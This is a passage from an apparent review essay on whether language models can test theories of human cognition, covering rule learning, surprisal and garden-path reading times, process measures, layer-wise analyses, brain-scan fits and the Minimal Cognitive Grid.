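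In a 2023 study, for example, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks, including transformers, on transcripts of speech to children and tested them on questions like the one about the accordion. The networks' answers fitted the wrong rule, based on word order, better than the correct one. This is a problem for anyone who thinks existing networks learn as children do. A nativist could also take it as support, but the networks had only transcripts, while children also hear intonation, see what people are talking about and want things from them. Any of these might help a learner find the correct rule, as might a better network.

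Another example is the BabyLM entries that used images. Their results were disappointing, probably because nobody has yet found a good way to combine images with so little text. Few people would conclude from them that seeing the world doesn't help children learn language. The same caution applies when Trott and colleagues infer from GPT-3's lower score that people need something besides language to reason about beliefs.

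Failures are more informative when researchers change one thing at a time. If many different networks fail when trained on as much language as a child hears, and all of them succeed once researchers add a preference for sentence structure, that is good evidence that the preference helps. It wouldn't show that the preference is innate in children, or that intonation or images couldn't have had the same effect.

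## Can a model's fit decide between rival theories of how people do a task?

Many psychological theories are about how people do a task, not what they would need in order to learn it. Researchers have used language models to test such theories in two ways. In work on rule learning, they treat the language model as a rival to the theory and compare how well each predicts people's answers. In work on reading, they use the language model to calculate a number that the theory needs to make predictions.

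### Learning what "wudsy" means

Suppose you see a small blue circle, a medium blue rectangle and a large green triangle, and have to guess which of them are "wudsy". You then learn that only the blue ones are. In the next set, a small yellow circle is wudsy too, so the rule could be "blue or small" but not just "blue".

Piantadosi, who later used language models to argue against innate grammar, published a study of this task with two colleagues in 2016. It used 112 rules, each with a list of 25 sets of objects, and about 22 people worked through each list. "And", "or" and "not" are enough to express 34 of the rules. In the other 78, whether an object fits the rule depends on the other objects in its set, as in "the only blue object". These rules need first-order logic, which adds "all" and "there is".

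A Bayesian model with a probabilistic language of thought best accounted for people's answers. It builds candidate rules by combining basic concepts, such as "blue", "circle" and "or". It gives shorter rules a higher starting probability, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities after each set.

Suppose "blue" starts out ten times as probable as "blue or small", and labels follow the true rule 95% of the time. After ten objects, "blue" has given the wrong label twice and "blue or small" never has. Each error divides the relative probability of "blue" by 0.95/0.05 = 19, so "blue or small" is now 19²/10, or about 36, times as probable. The model predicts whether people will call a new object wudsy by adding up the probabilities of all the rules the object fits, with some allowance for random answers.

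### Four experiments on rule learning

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models the same lists, with phrases such as "medium blue rectangle" in place of pictures. The prompt included the correct labels for all earlier sets.

The first experiment measured the accuracy of ten models. Over the last quarter of each list, people were right 83.5% of the time, Google's Gemma 7B 84.0% and GPT-4 81.3%. Like people, both models did better on the 34 simpler rules than on the others.

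In the second experiment, GPT-4 also had to state the rule it was using. Its labels agreed with its stated rule 96% of the time on the simpler rules, but the stated rules were often very different from the Bayesian model's. The table gives some examples from the end of the lists, with the share of known labels that GPT-4's rule matched.

| True rule | GPT-4's rule | Labels right | Bayesian model's most probable rule |
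|---|---|---|---|
| not a circle | triangle or rectangle | 100% | not a circle |
| blue or small | small triangle or small rectangle | 70% | blue or small |
| same colour as another object | large circle, medium triangle, or small circle that isn't green | 39% | same colour as an object of a different size or shape |

On the simpler rules, GPT-4 ended with a rule equivalent to the true one 44% of the time, compared with 82% for the Bayesian model. On the remaining rules, GPT-4 never did, while the Bayesian model did 23% of the time. GPT-4 mostly combined features of the objects that had been wudsy so far.

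For the third experiment, Loo and colleagues switched to Gemma, whose parameters are public, and trained it further on people's answers. On new lists for the same rules, its probabilities explained 84.8% of the variance in the share of people who called each object wudsy, and it fit their answers significantly better than the Bayesian model did. When they trained Gemma on the correct labels instead, it became more accurate but explained only 57.6% of the variance. Learning to solve the task was not enough to reproduce people's mistakes.

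The fourth experiment left 20 of the 112 rules out of the training. Gemma's fit on those rules did not differ significantly from its fit when training had included them, and was still much better than without any training on people's answers. But the 20 rules shared their parts with the other 92. The training made almost no difference to Gemma's fit on rules about which colour or shape was in the majority or minority, which have no counterpart among the 112.

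### Where the two models disagree

The cases where two models disagree are more useful for choosing between them than their overall fit, because human data can't favour either model if both make the same predictions. After the list for "blue or small", for example, a large blue circle is wudsy under the Bayesian model's rule but not under GPT-4's. A researcher could show that circle to people who had seen the same list, and at least one of the two predictions would be wrong.

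The existing data include some disagreements between the models, and these don't all favour the same one. For "same colour as another object", people and the Bayesian model became highly accurate by the end of the list, while the trained Gemma stayed near chance. For "the unique object", Gemma followed the rises and dips in people's accuracy more closely than the Bayesian model did.

Nobody knows which rules the participants had in mind, because their descriptions were too vague to use. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may string features together as GPT-4 does, which could explain why the Bayesian model fits people relatively poorly on the 78 harder rules. This is a good hypothesis to test, but the study doesn't show that any one model both produces the unusual rules and fits people closely, since the rules came from GPT-4 and the close fit came from a specially trained Gemma.

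Loo and colleagues conclude that neural networks "deserve consideration as empirically adequate models of logical thought", and that the language model is unlikely to be just the Bayesian model in another form. They call their evidence inconclusive on whether the two models differ in their basic concepts, in how they choose between rules, or in both. These conclusions seem about right for one task, although Gemma's failure on "same colour as another object" shows that it isn't adequate for every rule.

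### Free parameters and a choice of ten models

Loo and colleagues trained Gemma on people's answers because the Bayesian model's parameters had also been fitted to them. But the training adjusted about 2% of Gemma's parameters, which is well over 100 million and far more than the Bayesian model has. Testing Gemma on new lists and rules guards against it having merely memorised the training answers, but doesn't show how many other patterns of answers it could have learned equally well.

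A useful control would be to train Gemma on the answers of an invented learner, such as one who prefers long rules to short ones, and test it on new lists. If Gemma fitted this learner as well as it fits people, the 84.8% would mostly reflect how flexible the training is and, by the standard of severe testing, would be weak support for Gemma as a theory of human learning.

Loo and colleagues tried ten models and picked Gemma for its accuracy and public parameters, not for its fit to people, so the choice probably didn't inflate the fit much. Piantadosi and colleagues had also compared several sets of basic concepts and reported which fitted best. Still, the close fit is a result about Gemma alone. In an earlier study by Kevin Ellis, GPT-4, with no training on people's answers, explained only about 42% of the variance.

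### Surprisal theory

When people read, they spend longer on some words than others. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, a word takes longer to read the less predictable it is:

reading time = a + b × [−log₂ p(word | context)]

The part in square brackets is the word's surprisal, measured in bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, and therefore b milliseconds, to the reading time. Suppose that after "I purchased a", a reader gives "banana" a probability of 1/64 and "cassowary" 1/65,536. Their surprisals are 6 and 16 bits. If b is 2 milliseconds per bit, the reader should spend 20 milliseconds longer on "cassowary" than on "banana", apart from the effects of length and rarity. In the strongest version of the theory, predictability accounts for essentially all of a word's difficulty, including any caused by grammar.

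Psychologists used to estimate these probabilities by asking people to complete the sentence. But at a probability of 1 in 65,536, they would have to ask about 65,000 people to get "cassowary" once on average. A language model gives a probability for every word immediately, so most researchers now use one. But the p in the formula is the reader's probability, and the model's is a substitute, so any test of the theory that uses the model's probabilities also tests whether the model predicts words as readers do.

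### Larger models, worse fit

In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022), Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler investigated why better word predictors had begun to fit reading times worse. They tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. Oh and Schuler measured how much each model's surprisals improved predictions of reading times based on simpler facts, such as a word's length and its position in the sentence. The reading times came from 181 people who read stories and ten who read newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model improved the predictions most, and the improvement shrank with each larger model.

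The models predicted reading times that were too short for nouns, adjectives and especially names, and larger models underestimated them more. Oh and Schuler think the larger models have memorised so much text that they can predict words few readers would expect. In a 2023 follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, they found that most models predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, a tiny fraction of what current models are trained on.

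Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, suggest instead that larger models fit worse because they use more of the context than readers have time to use, whatever facts the models have memorised. Readers typically leave a word within a quarter of a second, and the brain has to start planning that eye movement even earlier. That may not be enough time to work out what the sentence means so far, so readers' predictions may often depend on little more than the previous word or two. Michaelov and Levy found that a model's surprisals correlated best with reading times at about the stage of training when its surprisals most resembled those based on simple counts of short word sequences.

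### The girl fed the lamb

A more serious problem for surprisal theory comes from garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong interpretation:

- The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm.
- The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm.

In the sentence without "who was", most readers assume that the girl is feeding the lamb, until "remained" shows that someone fed her lamb. van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) found that language models predict some slowdown in such sentences, but far less than readers show. In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with 2,000 people, who pressed a key to reveal each word.

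The researchers used ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, then applied that rate to the garden-path sentences. People read the word after "remained" 202 milliseconds more slowly in the misleading version, while GPT-2's surprisals predicted a slowdown of about 7 milliseconds. People's slowdown also varied by sentence type. It was 150 milliseconds for "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm" and 64 for "The girl found the lamb remained calm", but the predicted slowdowns were similar for all three types.

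Huang and colleagues give two possible explanations. Surprisal theory may be incomplete, because readers who discover a mistake also have to rebuild the sentence, which psychologists call reanalysis. Or the theory may be right, and GPT-2's predictions may differ from readers'. In that case, GPT-2 would have to assign "remained" a much higher probability than readers do.

### Dividing the blame

The philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a physicist never tests a hypothesis in isolation, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions behind the prediction is wrong. The more confident you were in the other assumptions, the more the failure counts against the hypothesis.

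Suppose you give surprisal theory a 60% chance of being right, and independently give a 50% chance that the language model predicts words as readers do. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the prediction of reading times succeeds only if both are right, which has a probability of 0.3. If the prediction fails, your belief in the theory should fall to (0.6 × 0.5)/0.7, or 43%. If separate evidence had already made you 95% sure of the language model, the same failure would reduce your belief in the theory to (0.6 × 0.05)/0.43, or 7%. The same reading times therefore count much more strongly against the theory when you have good evidence that the language model predicts words as readers do.

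### Making models less superhuman

Oh and Linzen mainly blame the models for the worsening fit on ordinary text. They propose training on no more than about 100 million words, making models forget facts that most readers don't know, and weakening their access to earlier parts of the text. They also suggest rewarding models for spreading probability over words with similar meanings. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis Presley was born still expects the name of a city, and may find a plausible wrong one fairly easy to read.

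The errors on names and the peak at two billion tokens both support this diagnosis. There is also some direct evidence about memory. When a passage is repeated, large models predict the repeated words almost perfectly, but people don't. In several studies, models fit reading times better when they were given only a few recent words or made to weight recent words more heavily.

But Oh and Linzen describe the evidence as observational and preliminary, and the results on memory are inconsistent. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that giving a model more human-like memory worsened its fit to reading times. Michaelov and Levy's explanation also predicts the peak at two billion tokens, so the peak can't be used to decide between the two explanations.

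The experiments Oh and Linzen propose would be more decisive. For instance, researchers could time people as they read sentences about real people and places, then ask which of the facts they already knew. If the models' extra knowledge causes the misfit, the models' surprisals should fit reading times much better for readers who knew the facts.

### Could a limited memory explain garden paths?

A defender of surprisal theory could suppose that language models keep several interpretations of a sentence at once while people keep only one or two. A reader who has discarded the right interpretation would find "remained" extremely surprising. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested this idea with networks that build explicit grammatical analyses, because researchers can limit how many analyses such a network keeps. They tried twelve limits,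 from 1 to 1,000 analyses.

The predicted slowdowns were largest with limits of roughly two to ten, as the defence requires, but were still far smaller than people's. They were smallest with a limit of one, because the analyses were so poor that "remained" was surprising in both versions of the sentence. Even when the researchers removed every analysis with the correct interpretation, the predicted slowdown was much too small, because the networks still gave "remained" too high a probability after an interpretation that makes it ungrammatical. These results are strong evidence against one explanation of the mismatch, though readers' expectations could differ from the networks' in other ways.

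### Reading forwards and going back

When people press a key to see each word, a slow response could mean that the word was unexpected or that the reader was reinterpreting the sentence. Eye tracking can partly separate these two causes. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (2026), Timkey, Huang and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading the same kinds of sentence and compared them with 409 sets of surprisals from language models. The table averages over three types of garden-path sentence and shows the effect at the word that reveals the reader's mistake.

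| Effect of the misleading version | People | Largest prediction from any model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the word when the eyes then move forwards | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often the eyes go back | 92% | 8% |
| Extra time before moving on, when the eyes go back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal accounts fairly well for the slowdown when people keep reading, but not for how often they go back or how long they spend when they do. The researchers take the match in forward reading as evidence that the models' expectations are close to people's. If they are, surprisal theory needs another process, probably reanalysis, to explain the rereading.

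They also checked whether a different formula relating surprisal to reading time could explain the results. Words with surprisals of 12 to 15 bits took about 800 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and about 1,840 in garden-path sentences, by the measure that includes rereading. No formula in which time depends only on these surprisals can give both figures. If the formula stays linear and only the probabilities are wrong, explaining even the low end of the estimated effect on the following word would require a difference of about 34 bits, meaning that readers would have to find the word about 17 billion times less probable in the misleading version than in the clear one.

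This is the strongest evidence so far that the theory, and not just the models, is at fault. Its weakness is that the researchers sorted the trials by what the reader did next. Readers who were badly misled on a trial may have been the ones who went back, leaving mostly less surprised readers in the forward group. The match in that group would then be weaker evidence about readers' expectations in general. Asking people to continue the sentence after "The girl fed the lamb" would be a separate check, although no feasible sample could measure probabilities as low as one in a billion.

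### A good fit also depends on assumptions

A theory can fit well for the wrong reason if the language model's errors happen to offset the theory's own. Suppose people read rare words slowly because those words take longer to recognise, however predictable they are. A small model's surprisals depend heavily on word frequency, so they would fit reading times even if readers predicted nothing. In Huang and colleagues' ordinary sentences, adding surprisal to word length, frequency and position hardly improved predictions of reading times. A good fit on such sentences is therefore weak support for surprisal theory, and the garden-path sentences are a much better test.

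The rule-learning study also depends on such an assumption. Loo and colleagues compared Gemma's probability that an object is wudsy with the share of people who said it was. If 70% of people say yes, everyone might be 70% sure. Or 70% might be certain of one rule and the rest certain of another, in which case Gemma could match the average without describing how any individual learns. Individual answers could help distinguish these possibilities. If people hold one rule at a time, someone who calls a large blue circle wudsy should nearly always say the same of a large blue triangle in the same set, whereas people who are 70% sure of each object would often give different answers.

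## What evidence beyond matching answers bears on mechanism?

Children learning to add can reach the same answer in different ways. They can count everything from 1, count on from the first number, or count on from the larger one. The table shows how many counts each method takes.

| Sum | Count everything | Count on from the first number | Count on from the larger number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
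| 4 + 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 + 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Three children who each use one of these methods will all answer 8 every time. In 1984 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also produce those outputs by the same steps, built from the same basic operations. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) equates weak equivalence with agreement at Marr's computational level and strong equivalence with agreement at his algorithmic level.

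The children's response times can show which method they use to add, though their answers can't. If each count takes about the same time, a child who counts on from the larger number should answer 2 + 6 as fast as 6 + 2, and 4 + 4 more slowly. In 1972, Guy Groen and John Parkman found that this method fitted first-graders' response times best.

Psychologists also look at how errors change as problems get harder. A child who counts will often be wrong by one, and more often on sums that need more counts. Psychologists can also test transfer to new problems, because a child who counts can manage an unfamiliar sum while one who has only memorised answers can't. Distraction should disrupt counting more than recall. Brain injuries can also show that processes are separate, since some patients lose their multiplication tables but can still subtract.

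All of these have a rough counterpart in a language model.

| Evidence in people | Nearest counterpart in a language model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Layers needed to settle on an answer, or length of written reasoning | Every token passes through the same number of layers |
| Errors as problems get harder | Errors on the same problems | Many current models make too few |
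| Transfer | Problems with a new structure | The training data may include similar ones |
| Distraction | Irrelevant text or a second task in the prompt | It may not burden a model as it burdens a person |
| Brain damage | Switching off parts of the network | The parts may have no counterpart in a brain |

A model's written reasoning can be misleading evidence about mechanism. Richardson and colleagues cite several studies in which it didn't reflect the computation that produced the answer.

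### Is strong equivalence too much to ask?

Richardson and colleagues think Pylyshyn's standard is too demanding for comparing a brain with a computer. They would instead compare people and machines on seven features of how they work, such as revising after a failure and tolerating uncertainty. Such a comparison may be useful for studying long projects, but it is too coarse for testing theories of a particular task. The three children could match on all seven features and still add in different ways. The requirement of shared steps is also easier to meet for one task at a time, since a computer program can count on from the larger number just as a child does.

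Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) apply Pylyshyn's idea to Centaur in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*. They imagine a demon that knows exactly what procedure any participant or model follows in an experiment. The demon would conclude that Centaur does the same thing in all 160 of its training experiments, reading the beginning of a story about a participant and continuing it.

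In each experiment, Centaur does the same thing, which is to continue a text. Described that broadly, people also do the same thing in most experiments, since they look at a screen and press keys. This description leaves out the internal steps, which might be quite different when a network continues a story about gambling and one about memory. Only evidence about those steps can show whether they differ.

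### The same scores, different behaviour

In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of such differences in 30 short tasks. They compared 97 people with 150 runs of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used the same web pages as the people. People's and models' scores did not differ significantly on 13 of the tasks.

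The researchers then trained a classifier to tell people from models on each task. They measured its success by the probability that it rates a random person as more human than a random model run, so guessing would score 0.5. On the 13 tasks, it reached 0.55 from scores alone and 0.88 from process measures, such as how often someone repeats a choice after a win or which part of a list they forget.

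On three tasks that the researchers could put into text, Centaur's process measures differed from people's by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for the general models. Training on people's choices apparently taught Centaur more than which option people prefer.

Rmus and colleagues also trained models to reproduce the process measures. This reduced the difference to 0.22 on the tasks used in training. On other tasks it was 0.66, no better than the 0.62 for models trained only on people's choices. Matching a process measure, like matching answers, is therefore much weaker evidence once a model has been trained to do it.

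These measures still describe behaviour. The models received a screenshot for each decision, so some differences, such as the order of their clicks on pictures, could come from how they used the web page rather than how they solved the problem.

### Uncertainty as a substitute for response time

Since every token passes through the same number of layers, researchers need some other quantity to compare with response times. For reading times, they usually use surprisal. Binz and colleagues instead used Centaur's uncertainty about each response, since people respond more slowly when they are more uncertain which response to give (Hick's law). They measured Centaur's uncertainty by the entropy of its choice probabilities, which is 0.69 for two equally likely options and 0.20 for a split of 95% to 5%. This entropy gave the R² of 0.87 for response times, compared with 0.77 for the cognitive models.

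Da Pelo and colleagues object that the entropies contain no information beyond the choice probabilities that Centaur was trained to get right. A lookup table with the correct probabilities would give the same entropies and predict response times equally well. The result is therefore a useful prediction, but it provides very little evidence about the steps Centaur takes to reach its choices. The R² also includes variance explained by the regression's adjustments for groups in the data, such as slow and fast participants.

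### Watching an answer form across layers

In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) converted the activity at each intermediate layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. This method, called the logit lens, gives a rough picture of which answer the model ranks highest at each layer.

Many people think of Chicago when they hear "the capital of Illinois", although the capital is Springfield. The researchers tracked the log-odds of the correct answer against the tempting one across the model's layers. Suppose the log-odds fall to −2 at layer 20, turn positive at layer 35 and end at 1 in layer 40. Chicago is then the more likely answer at layer 20, and Springfield is more likely from layer 35 on. The "change of mind" score is 2, which is how strongly the log-odds favoured Chicago at layer 20, and the "time to decision"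 is 35 layers.

The researchers applied these measures to 18 base language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. Models generally took more layers to settle on the right answer when there was a tempting wrong one. In those cases, they also switched answers between layers more often on capitals and on unusual animals, such as whales, but not on syllogisms or on sentences that went against gender stereotypes. Mid-sized models switched most. On the capitals, GPT-2 tended to favour the tempting answer in all layers, while the largest Llama model tended to favour the correct one.

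Hu and colleagues then compared the layers with human data, including response times, typing and mouse movements. For capitals, they recorded every keystroke of 56 people, including deletions. They predicted each human measure from the model's final probabilities, then checked whether adding a measure of change across layers improved the prediction. It often did, including in a separate test of two image-recognition models, so the layers contain information about human difficulty that the final probabilities lack. Larger models weren't always better, and on animals they predicted people's responses less well than smaller models did.

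This is better evidence about processing than Centaur's entropies, but it is far from showing that models and people go through the same steps. The researchers tried many combinations of models and measures, and many had almost no relationship with the human data. The logit lens can also give misleading results for early layers, although a more refined version gave similar results where it was available.

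A more basic problem is that a common cause can make a question hard for both people and models even if they answer it in completely different ways. Chicago appears in far more text than Springfield, and people hear about it more often, which could make it hard for both to name the capital of Illinois. In Michaelov and Levy's study of reading times, the best-fitting models behaved much like counts of short word sequences, yet nobody thinks people understand a story that way.

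### Predicting brain scans

Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity with activity in the brain. Binz and colleagues used brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task, with cover stories that Centaur had not seen in training. The procedure was roughly this:

1. Give the model a text version of the session and record the activity in one of its layers before each choice and after each outcome.
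2. Compress these thousands of numbers into a smaller set that keeps 95% of their variance.
3. For each person and brain region, fit a regression that predicts the region's activity from this smaller set, using two of the three blocks of scans.
4. Predict the remaining block and correlate the predictions with the actual activity.

Centaur predicted brain activity better than Llama at every layer tested (p ≤ 0.001), with a correlation of about 0.37 at its best layer. So training on people's choices also improved the fit to brain activity, which Centaur was not trained to match. A standard cognitive model did much worse, though it also provided far fewer predictors for the regression.

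In another data set, five people had read 1,000 short sentences. The average improvement over Llama was only 0.007 (95% interval 0.0002 to 0.013) and wasn't significant in any single layer. The researchers included this test mainly to check that training had not worsened the fit on unrelated material.

Da Pelo and colleagues asked whether high correlations with brain data are easy to get. They gave general-purpose language models a description of the two-step task and an example of activity in 14 brain regions, then told the models to write an activity value for each region at every decision. These values correlated with people's actual brain activity at 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1.

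These correlations are far higher than Centaur's, but they measure how well a model predicts differences between brain regions, whereas Binz and colleagues tested whether it could predict the rises and falls within each region. Suppose activity is always about 5 in a visual region, 3 in a movement region and 1 in a memory region. A model that copies "5, 3, 1" from its instructions for every decision will have a nearly perfect correlation across regions, even though its predictions never change. Da Pelo and colleagues accept that the two figures aren't comparable and that their models may have partly reproduced the example in their instructions. Their result is a good warning about correlations across regions, but it doesn't show that models without Centaur's training fit the brain equally well. A better reason for doubt, which they also raise, is that the gap between Centaur and Llama narrowed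 in the deeper layers.

Even a high correlation of the kind Binz and colleagues measured would not show that the model and the brain share a mechanism. If a brain region responds to winning treasure, any model whose activity reflects the word "treasure" can help predict that region's activity, whatever the model or the brain then does with the information. The regression also uses whichever parts of the model's activity happen to fit the brain data and can ignore the rest.

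The order of processing gives a slightly stronger test. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compared 17 language models with the brain activity of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. The models' early layers best matched early brain responses, and their deeper layers best matched later ones. This was true of both transformers and recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep a running summary. The match therefore isn't evidence for one design over the other, though the brain and both kinds of model may share something more abstract, such as handling a word's form before its meaning in context.

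### Changing a variable inside the model

Researchers can study what a model computes by training a small classifier to read some property from the model's internal activity. Lin (2025) calls this internal probing in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does with a causal intervention, in which they change the activity and observe what happens to the answer. In one version, activation patching, they copy activity from the model's processing of one prompt into its processing of another.

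The two-step task shows how this could test a theory. Suppose the prompt describes a game in which the ship on the left usually flies to the blue planet and the ship on the right usually flies to the red planet, and the participant has just found treasure on the red planet. A planner should choose the ship on the right.

If researchers find activity in Centaur that seems to represent the routes, they could replace it with activity from a game in which the routes are reversed. Centaur should then favour the left ship if it plans with these routes, but its choice shouldn't change if it only repeats whatever was last rewarded. Predicting a switch to the left ship is much more specific than predicting a different answer, which almost any damage to the network could produce.

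In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues found that seven-month-olds could learn the difference between patterns such as "ga ti ga" and "ga ti ti" and recognise them in new syllables. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a written version of the task. They proposed that some of the model's attention heads replace each item with an abstract role, others work out which role comes next, and a third group retrieves the item with that role. When they copied activity between problems that differed in these roles, the model's answers tended to change as they had predicted.

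This is good evidence about how the model does the task, but not about how infants do it. Researchers can't copy activity from one infant's brain to another's, so they would need to use the proposed steps to predict something about infants, such as which patterns they should find hardest to learn, and then test that prediction.

### The Minimal Cognitive Grid

The Minimal Cognitive Grid, which Antonio Lieto proposed in 2021, combines several kinds of evidence into one score. It covers how far a model uses the mechanisms in a theory of human cognition (the functional/structural ratio), how many kinds of task it can do (generality), and how well its accuracy, errors and timing match people's (performance match). Da Pelo and colleagues, who include Lieto, applied it to Centaur on the two-step task, scoring its structure as 0 or 1 on each of four requirements.

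| Requirement | Weight | Centaur | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns immediately from each reward | 1/3 | 0 | Its parameters stay fixed during the task |
| Plans using the ships' usual routes | 1/3 | 0 | It has no explicit representation of the routes |
| Remembers earlier events | 1/6 | 1 | It can look back through the prompt |
| Has a limited memory, as people do | 1/6 | 0 | It can use far more than three or four items |

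The structural score S is therefore 1/6, and the functional/structural ratio is (1 − S)/(S + 0.01) = 4.72. The index is 1/(1 + 4.72) = 0.17, where a higher figure means a closer match to human mechanisms. Centaur scores 0.37 for generality because it covers three of four cognitive areas but has no senses or movement, which count for half of that score. Its performance match is 0.96, without any score for timing. The index counts for half of the total, and generality and performance match count for a quarter each, so the total is 0.42 out of 1.

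Separating structure from performance is a good idea because it stops a close behavioural match from hiding a lack of evidence about mechanism. Da Pelo and colleagues call the method "non-subjective", but the structural scores depend on judgement. They gave Centaur 0 for planning without looking inside it for a representation of the routes. If a causal test found one and the score became 1, the total would rise to about 0.59. That is above the range of 0.32 to 0.51 from the researchers' sensitivity check, which varied only the weights.

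Centaur's score of zero for learning is also debatable. Its parameters don't change during the task, but its internal activity does, and could contain an estimate that rises and falls with each reward. Oddly, the performance match takes a cognitive model's NLL of 0.58 as the human baseline and lowers the score for any difference from it, so Centaur loses points for predicting people better than that model does.

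### Which evidence should change your mind?

If you have no strong view about whether a model works as people do, the most valuable results are those that would be unlikely if it didn't. If you start at 20% again, and expect a correlation with brain data with probability 0.9 when the mechanism is shared and 0.7 when it isn't, finding one should raise your belief only to 24%. These numbers are invented, but the probability without a shared mechanism can't be very low when such different networks fit the same brain data. A total from the Minimal Cognitive Grid should change your belief even less, because it mostly summarises evidence and judgements that you could assess separately.

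Timing and errors deserve more weight when the rival theories make different predictions, as they do for 2 + 6 and 6 + 2. A causal test combined with a matching human experiment would be even more persuasive. In the two-step task, people doing a demanding second task at the same time plan less and rely more on repeating rewarded choices. Suppose researchers found the activity in Centaur that represents the routes, confirmed by patching that it controls planning, and then weakened it. If Centaur works as people do, it should shift towards repeating rewarded choices, rather than choosing at random, and by about as much as distracted people do on the same new problems. If you gave that result a probability of 0.6 with a shared mechanism and 0.05 without one, seeing it should raise your belief in a shared mechanism from 20% to 75%.

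The opposite result would be almost as useful. Suppose weakening the routes didn't change Centaur's choices, but removing its record of which keys the participant had pressed made its predictions much less accurate. Centaur would then probably fit people well in this task because it picks up their habits, not because it plans the way they do.
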